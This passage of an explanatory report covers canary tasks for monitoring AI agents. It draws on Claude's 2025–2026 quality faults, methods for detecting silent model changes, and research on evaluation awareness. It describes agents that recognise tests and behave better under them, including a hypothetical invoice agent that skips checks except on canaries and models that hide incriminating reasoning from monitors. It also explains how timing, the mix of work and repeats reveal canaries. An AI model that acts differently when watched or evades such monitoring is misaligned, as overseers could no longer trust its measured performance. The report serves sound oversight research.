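| Lost reasoning | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | Sessions that had once been idle for an hour kept losing the model's earlier reasoning. |
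| Length limits | April 16 to 20, 2026 | An instruction to write less made the model worse at coding. |

The routing error shows how hard it can be to detect a fault that affects few requests. It first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

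Suppose a company had been running canaries at the time. If each canary had been as likely as any other request to reach a wrong server, and every canary that reached one had failed, a healthy failure rate of 2% would have risen to only 2.8% in the early weeks. Detecting that rise would have taken more than 200 times as many canaries as detecting the degraded invoice agent. In the worst hour, the failure rate would have been about 18%, close to the invoice agent's 20%, and the company would have detected the fault quickly.

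Anthropic's routing tended to send follow-up messages to the same server, so some users had a much worse experience than others. An agent's real work could therefore have kept going to a wrong server while its canaries, run in a fresh session or on a copy of the agent, went to a correct one.

Anthropic was already running benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and it tried changes on small groups first. It found that these evaluations didn't capture the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. This fits the recoveries in the decoy experiment. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that its privacy rules kept engineers from reading many of the conversations where the faults appeared.

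Even after finding a fault, Anthropic needed time to work out which models it affected. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted a notice about a bug that affected Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from August 26 to September 5. He also quoted an earlier notice about a 56.5-hour decline in Opus 4.1, after which Anthropic found the same problem in Opus 4. In the incident log *Model output quality* (2025), the company added Opus 3 to the list of affected models on September 12. An operator who finds a fault in one agent should therefore run canaries on other agents and models that share its software.

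The faults of 2026 got past Anthropic's checks in different ways. In one case, internal tests had shown slightly lower performance at the reduced reasoning effort, but Anthropic accepted this in return for faster replies. It reversed the decision after users said they preferred better answers. A canary can measure this kind of decline, but somebody still has to judge how much it matters.

Two unrelated changes made the lost reasoning harder to find. One was an internal experiment, and the other was a new way of displaying the model's reasoning that suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause. It later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code, and Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. One of Anthropic's remedies is for more of its staff to use exactly the version that customers have,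 and canaries also need to run on that version.

The decline looked random because the three changes started and ended on different dates and affected different users. The complaints lasted six weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported on them for Fortune on April 14 in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, nine days before Anthropic published its explanation.

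After the 2025 faults, Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on its production systems. In 2026 its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce problems, this time caused by faults in the product rather than in the systems that run the models. Anthropic then promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and to make slower, more gradual releases of any change that might make the model less capable. It hasn't published figures on how many faults either set of checks has caught.

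### What the Claude faults imply for risk scores

Five of the six faults came from changes that no one could have predicted from an agent's own history. A risk score based on how full an agent's memory is or the time since its last reset would have stayed the same when Anthropic changed its servers or instructions. The exception was the lost reasoning, which depended on how long a session had been idle. A score that counts recent errors could have risen once the faults began to cause mistakes.

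In these cases, the change itself would have been a more useful trigger. An operator could raise the canary rate for every agent whenever the model or its software changes, but only if the operator learns of the change. Anthropic's new policy of testing each change to its instructions follows the same logic.

The risk of a change is also hard to judge in advance. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* suggests treating a wording change as low-impact if it doesn't affect permissions or tools, and a change to how an agent retrieves its memory as medium-impact. Under that scheme, Anthropic's instruction to write less would probably have counted as low-impact and received one of the lightest trials, but it lowered two models' scores by 3% on one evaluation.

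Small declines like that are hard to detect from outside. Anthropic's 2025 account prompted an independent tracker that gives Claude Code a fixed selection of programming tasks every day, as described in Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. The tasks have known answers and run on the actual product, so the tracker is close to a public canary system with a constant rate.

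If a tracker of this kind runs 50 tasks a day and the agent normally solves half of them, one day's result is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, and a week's by about 5. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point drop, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the tracker would need about 1,700 tasks. Running them would take 34 days, and the length limits were in place for four.

### Detecting silent changes with fixed prompts

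A company that uses someone else's model may not hear about changes to it. Several researchers have tried to detect such changes by sending the same prompts repeatedly and comparing the replies. These experiments serve as a proxy for the routine part of canary testing, though most use prompts without a correct answer.

*You've Changed* (2025) compares large samples of text that a model has written at different times, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether chance could explain the largest gap between two distributions. The method also detected subtle prompt injection, where an attacker slips instructions into a model's input. The paper proposes that developers share the cost by running public observatories for models.

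The single-letter check by Chauvin and colleagues compares log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to the likeliest tokens. These vary a little from one request to the next even when nobody has changed the model, so a simple check for equality would raise constant false alarms. The researchers instead average the values for each token over two periods and compute

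S = (1/n) · Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the averages for token i in the two periods and n is the number of tokens. They then shuffle the replies between the periods many times and recompute S. If few of the shuffled values are as large as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

Researchers tested this on five open-weight models, whose weights (internal numbers) anyone can download. They made 58 altered versions of each model by training it a little more, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* reports a similar test, on nine models, of a method that needs only ordinary replies.

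In the next table, accuracy is the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | What it sends at each check | Models tested | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | One letter | 5 | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | Five short inputs, three times each | 9 | 0.90 | $2.20 |
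| Known-answer questions | 100 algebra questions | 5 | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of replies | 25 prompts | 5 | 0.67 | $146 |

The algebra questions are the most similar of these to canary tasks, and they may be as accurate as the single letter, given the large uncertainty in the figures. DailyBench, which tested five models with benchmark questions four times a day, closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

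Border inputs are sensitive to changes in a model because they produce ties. Suppose a model gives the tokens "A" and "B" exactly the same probability after some short input. At temperature zero, where the model chooses its most likely token, it sometimes returns "A" and sometimes "B". Almost any change to the model's weights breaks the tie, and the model then returns the same one of the two tokens every time.

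Three identical replies to one such input are weak evidence that the model has changed, because an unchanged model would produce them with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. For five inputs, the probability falls to 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, so the method combines several inputs. An input with one clearly favoured reply is almost useless at temperature zero, because the model keeps returning that reply after a small change.

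The researchers found border inputs for 78% of the 131 commercial services they tried. The method can detect small changes, with an accuracy of 0.87 even when the only alteration was a single step of extra training. But it works because the choice between the two tokens is arbitrary, so a changed reply doesn't show whether the model can still do its job.

### Results from commercial services

Accuracy is harder to establish in live use because providers rarely disclose changes. Chauvin and colleagues checked commercial services hourly, collecting more than 1.7 million replies, and compared each day's 24 replies with the previous 24. They raised an alarm only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. They found 37 suspected changes in 29 of the 189 served models, and 34 of the 37 were in open-weight models, which users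 might expect to be more stable.

Of four providers asked about some of these changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Nebius did say that it makes changes regularly. So nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 alarms were correct or how many changes the method missed.

In the test of border inputs, researchers checked 53 served models once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public change log clearly confirms one of them, showing that the company had redirected requests for a model with 7 billion parameters to an entirely different one with 14 billion. Two of the other changes may match another entry in the same log.

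The invoice company could sensibly use such a check to trigger canaries. Chauvin and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which a cheap, sensitive check runs often and a fuller investigation follows when it detects a change. The company could send a few short prompts every hour and, after an alarm, move all the agents on that model to the elevated canary rate. The canaries would then show whether the new model handles invoices worse than the old one. This trigger has better support than one based on an agent's age because researchers have tested the detector, though they haven't tested it in combination with canaries.

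It would also miss some faults. All three of the 2026 faults were in Anthropic's products and did not affect the interface that other companies use to access its models, so prompts sent to that interface would have returned normal replies for the whole six weeks.

### Choosing checks according to risk

Two recent proposals come closer to varying the checks themselves. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) adds a limited number of test trials to an agent's operating records, focusing on situations that the agent often encounters but the records cover poorly. For example, if the invoice company had few records of changed bank details but expected a new agent to see many such cases, it would test those first. The aim is to estimate the agent's overall performance accurately on a small budget. A gap in the records isn't a sign that the agent is about to fail, so the proposal supports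 choosing better canaries more than it supports injecting them more often.

*A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) compares ways of auditing an organisation that may try to game the audits. Over 12 rounds, the auditor can check once, every third round, or in four rounds chosen at random. Another policy checks every third round and also flags any report based on fewer than 500 cases, which makes it harder to hide a problem behind a small sample. In the policy most like canary injection, the auditor follows a rule, fixed in advance, that selects rounds based on what has happened so far. But the audits examine an organisation's reports rather than an agent's work.

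Fixed probes have detected real changes in models, including one that also appears in a provider's own records. But no experiment has shown that a risk score directs extra canaries to the agents about to fail, or that doing so prevents more harm than spreading the same canaries evenly.

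## Can an agent tell a canary task from real work?

When asked, current models can often tell a standard test from real use, but tests rebuilt from real use are much harder for them to spot. How much this matters depends on why the agent is failing. Recognising a canary helps an agent that follows the rules only when it seems to be under test, but not one whose context is so cluttered that it misreads invoices.

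### Two kinds of failure

The first kind of fault limits what the agent can do. The six faults in Claude described earlier were of this kind, because a server fault or a lost piece of reasoning affects a canary task as much as a real one. The earlier calculations' assumptions about canary results hold for such faults.

With the second kind, the agent's behaviour depends on whether it judges a task to be a test. Suppose the invoice agent has started skipping the bank account check to finish sooner, but still does the check when an invoice looks planted. It will pass the canaries it recognises and keep paying wrong accounts.

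| Canary result | If the fault persists under test | If the agent behaves better under test |
|---|---|---|
| A failure | Evidence of degradation | Still evidence of degradation |
| A long run of passes | Evidence that the agent is healthy | Weak evidence about real work |
| The failure rate | An estimate of the rate on similar real work | A lower limit on that rate |
| No failures after an update | Evidence that the update did no harm | Evidence only about tasks that look like tests |

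### What recognition costs

Let a be the share of canaries that a degraded agent recognises and then always passes. It fails the others at its usual rate, so the operator sees a failure rate of

(1 − a) · p1

and the mean wait for the first failure becomes

1 / (n · (1 − a) · p1) days

If the invoice agent recognises 80% of its canaries and handles those correctly, its failure rate on canaries falls from 20% to 4%, although it still mishandles 20% of real invoices. At 10 canaries a day, the mean wait for a failed canary grows from half a day to 2.5 days. Getting back to half a day would take 50 canaries a day. If the agent recognises every canary, adding more will not expose its failures on real invoices.

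By the earlier cost formula, the cheapest response is to raise the rate from 10 to about 22 canaries a day, which is not enough to restore the old delay. The total cost then rises from $10 to $22.

The factor of five applies to the wait for a single failure, and it understates the problem if the operator also has to distinguish degradation from ordinary slips. Suppose a degraded agent fails 2% of the canaries it recognises, the same rate as a healthy agent. Its overall failure rate is then 5.6%, and each canary provides about a thirteenth of the evidence it would without recognition. A failure is 2.8 times as likely from a degraded agent as from a healthy one, instead of ten times. Lowering the probability of degradation from 10% to 1% takes about 64 passes instead of 12.

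The operator can't directly observe a, the share of canaries the agent recognises, but can compare the agent's error rates on canaries and real work. Suppose a clerk reviews 100 recent invoices and finds 20 mistakes, while the agent fails only 4% of its canaries. Either the agent recognises about 80% of the canaries, or the canaries are easier than real invoices. The comparison doesn't help while the agent is healthy, because both rates are then about 2%.

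### How a higher rate can give canaries away

The formula treats a, the share of canaries the agent recognises, as fixed, but it may rise with the canary rate. How soon the company detects a fault depends on n(1 − a), the number of unrecognised canaries a day. At 2 canaries a day and 20% recognition, this number is 1.6. At 10 a day and 80% recognition, it is 2.0, so running five times as many canaries adds only 25% more unrecognised ones. If recognition at 10 a day exceeds 84%, the company would detect the fault sooner by running 2 a day.

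Extra canaries change the mix of work, which is one way an agent could learn to spot them. If one real invoice in 200 has changed bank details, the agent sees about one a day. If half the canaries also have changed bank details, then at 2 canaries a day, half of all such invoices are tests. At 10 a day, five in six are tests, and at 50 a day, 96% are. An agent that remembers how these cases turned out could learn to treat a changed account as a sign of a test. The company can limit this by spreading extra canaries over many kinds of invoice, including ordinary ones that the agent should pay.

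Timing can also give canaries away. Follow-up canaries after a failure might add ten invoices to an hour that normally has 25, and a nightly batch of canaries arrives when no real invoices do. Repeated canaries can be recognizable too, and a higher injection rate makes repeats start sooner because it uses up a fixed pool faster.

Running canaries on snapshot copies of the agent removes most of these clues, because the working agent never sees the canaries and each copy sees only one. A copy can still notice something odd about the task or the stand-in systems.

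### How well models recognise tests

Researchers use "evaluation awareness" to mean either a model's ability to tell that it is being tested or signs that it thinks it is. They measure it by asking the model, reading its reasoning, or examining its internal activity, and these measures can disagree.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether 746 records of conversations and agent runs came from tests (413) or real use (333). They followed each record with up to five questions, such as whether a user needed the output or an evaluator would score it. They chose the questions separately for each model to get its best performance.

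The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than that company's older models.

These scores don't translate directly into a, because they describe a ranking and not the share of tests a model would notice during its work. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit, reasoning that a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. That assumes the model answers honestly, which they didn't test. Some of the clues were also unrelated to the tasks. In real conversations, the identity of the model that wrote the replies accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversation looked.

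Comments in a model's reasoning give only a lower limit on how often it recognises a test, since it can do so without mentioning it. Li and colleagues cite an Apollo Research study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs where it schemed. They also cite Anthropic's 2025 report that the rate of such reasoning in Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. By contrast, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely voiced such suspicions in its tests.

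The spread comes partly from different scenarios and may also come partly from grading. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reproduces a rubric that gives 10 out of 10 to a model that says unprompted that it is being tested and explains how it knows. A model that says it is playing a role and explains why gets at least 7, even if it never mentions a test.

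Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, show why voiced awareness of being tested is hard to interpret. Anthropic found significantly more voiced awareness in Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. It described Mythos 5's rates of awareness as significant and "not always verbalized". Opus 4.6 appeared to improve on Opus 4.5 in voiced awareness, but further analysis suggested that it could often recognise tests without saying so, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

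Internal activity can reveal some of this unspoken awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier that read models' internal activity separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in each of six models. According to hugobowne's summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic found internal signs of suspicion in about 29% of the records from its main behavioural tests of Mythos Preview. A company that rents a model usually can't inspect the model's internal activity, so it must rely on the other measures.

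### Does recognition change behaviour?

An agent could recognise every canary and still handle it exactly like real work, in which case a would be zero. In several experiments, researchers have looked for a difference in behaviour by telling models whether they are in a test.

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) tested how a short note before each prompt affected models' refusal rates. Compared with a note describing ordinary deployment, a note announcing a formal, scored safety evaluation raised refusal rates by 13.8 percentage points for harmful requests and 3.9 points for harmless ones. A note mentioning only that the operator logged responses for service quality raised them by 2.5 and 0.4 points.

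The rise on harmless requests could cause false alarms on canaries. If suspicion made a healthy invoice agent hold an extra 3.9% of the invoices it should pay, its failure rate on those canaries would go from 2% to about 6%. The company would therefore have to measure p0 on canaries as recognisable as the ones it uses later.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found less consistent effects, with significant changes in 21 of 140 comparisons on harmful requests. Telling models that a grader would assess the reply lowered average compliance by about five percentage points, but so did telling them that the situation was real. A framing may therefore make a model more careful without making it think of a test.

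The answer also depends on the grader. In the pilot experiments of *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), only one family of instruction-trained models refused more under a test framing than under a deployment framing. The differences between families mostly disappeared when a second model judged the same responses.

Directly changing a model's suspicion also gives mixed results. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* cites Anthropic's finding that suppressing Sonnet 4.5's voiced awareness of being tested sometimes made harmful actions more likely in scenarios designed to tempt it. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work on open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing voiced awareness had at most small effects on their answers. Anthropic also judged that awareness and reasoning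 about grading had "only modest behavioral effects" in Opus 4.8.

A clean result can be hard to interpret. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra by placing a forbidden shortcut in a set of difficult hacking problems. According to *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol took the shortcut most of the time and Astra never did, but Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of its runs. Astra may be better behaved, or it may have avoided the shortcut because it recognised a test.

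Apollo Research tested Astra before release and concluded that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" either way, according to the AI news outlet Transformer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment results. It adds that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, so a monitor that reads the reasoning may miss more.

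These experiments mostly concern refusals and rule-breaking, so they are relevant to canaries that test whether an agent stays within its authority. They provide little evidence about whether a model reads totals more accurately when it suspects a test.

### Tests built from real usage

The strongest evidence that a test can pass for real work comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Because the conversations were real, most of the usual signs of a test were absent.

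The researchers compared these rebuilt conversations with real ones and with standard tests, using GPT-5.2 throughout. A separate copy of the model judged whether each record came from a test, and other monitors read the model's reasoning. The last column shows upper limits, calculated from the finding that all three rates were within 2.6 times those in real conversations.

| Sign of evaluation awareness | Standard tests | Real conversations | Rebuilt conversations |
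|---|---|---|---|
| The separate copy labels the record a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% | At most 14% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% | At most 0.05% |
| The model reasons about how others will oversee or grade it | 0.84% to 76% | 0.12% | At most 0.3% |

If a degraded agent recognised 14% of its canaries and passed every one it recognised, detection would take about 16% longer. If it recognised 98.9%, detection would take about 90 times as long. The copy relied largely on obvious clues such as exam-style questions, so realistic canaries could undo most of this delay. But a chat reply is much easier to reproduce than an invoice task with a purchase order, a supplier record and a payment system.

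Williams and colleagues worked on that problem using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A second model imitated the replies of the agent's tools. When that model had little information, a judge mistook its runs for the real ones in only 11.6% of paired comparisons. The researchers then gave it the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge couldn't tell simulated runs from real ones. The invoice company could similarly use logged replies from its real systems to make its stand-ins more convincing.

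Imperfect copies of the environment can distort results as well as make a test easier to detect. Tests on the rebuilt conversations predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual figure was 35.2, and most of the error seems to have come from differences between the rebuilt and live settings.

Unlike canaries made from past invoices, rebuilt conversations also lack known correct answers, so a model has to grade them.

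Some suspicion is harmless because real work would cause it too. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment, using records of the institute's staff working with Claude Code. If the tests contain the same mix of tasks as real use, suspicion caused by the task should be about as common in both. An invoice with a strange bank account might look like a test to the agent even when a real fraudster sent it. The company needs to remove clues that only canaries have, such as a stand-in system that replies too quickly.

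### Blind tests in forensic laboratories

Forensic laboratories have the same problem with human analysts. In a declared proficiency test, analysts know that a sample is a test but not what it contains, whereas in a blind test the sample arrives as ordinary casework. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes how laboratories may analyse a declared sample several times and report the average, although they would analyse a real one only once. It also mentions anecdotal reports of laboratories that stop other work and recalibrate their instruments for a declared test.

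This extra care can prevent ordinary mistakes as well as misconduct. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1977 study in which laboratories made more false positive and false negative errors on blind samples than on declared ones. An agent that makes extra lookups when it suspects a test could look more accurate on canaries for the same reason.

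Hundl and colleagues describe a blind programme at the Houston Forensic Science Center, where staff outside the testing sections prepared fake cases with known answers. By 2018, the target was 5% of each section's monthly casework, the same proportion as 10 canaries beside 200 invoices. Between 2015 and 2018, analysts completed 901 blind samples and recognised 51 as tests. The table leaves out 40 of the 901 because examiners knew that these second examinations of firearms evidence were checks.

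| Type of work | Blind samples completed | Recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Firearms | 25 | 3 (12%) |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 (11%) |
| Developing fingerprints | 34 | 3 (9%) |
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 (3%) |
| Comparing fingerprints | 107 | 1 (1%) |
| DNA, digital devices, audio and video | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 861 | 51 (6%) |

Many of the clues came from how the tests were prepared. The handwriting on the forms was too neat, and a gun came from the laboratory's own reference collection. Others came from sending similar samples close together. Several toxicology kits with consecutive case numbers landed in one batch, and two analysts who worked near each other noticed that their drug samples gave almost identical readings. The centre responded by giving drug samples to analysts who didn't sit side by side and by using real evidence that the police had marked for destruction.

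At a recognition rate of 6%, the formula above gives a detection delay only about 6% longer. However, some analysts may have recognised samples without reporting them. The centre reduced this risk by giving a coffee-shop gift card for each correct report and charging $1 for each wrong one. Analysts completed every sample satisfactorily, so the results can't show whether they worked more accurately on the samples they recognised.

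The invoice company can run a similar check by giving a separate copy of the agent a mix of finished canaries and real invoices and asking which were tests. If the copy answers honestly and labels both as tests equally often, the agent probably doesn't recognise the canaries while it works. If the copy picks out the canaries, its explanations can help the company find the clues, much as the analysts' reports did in Houston.
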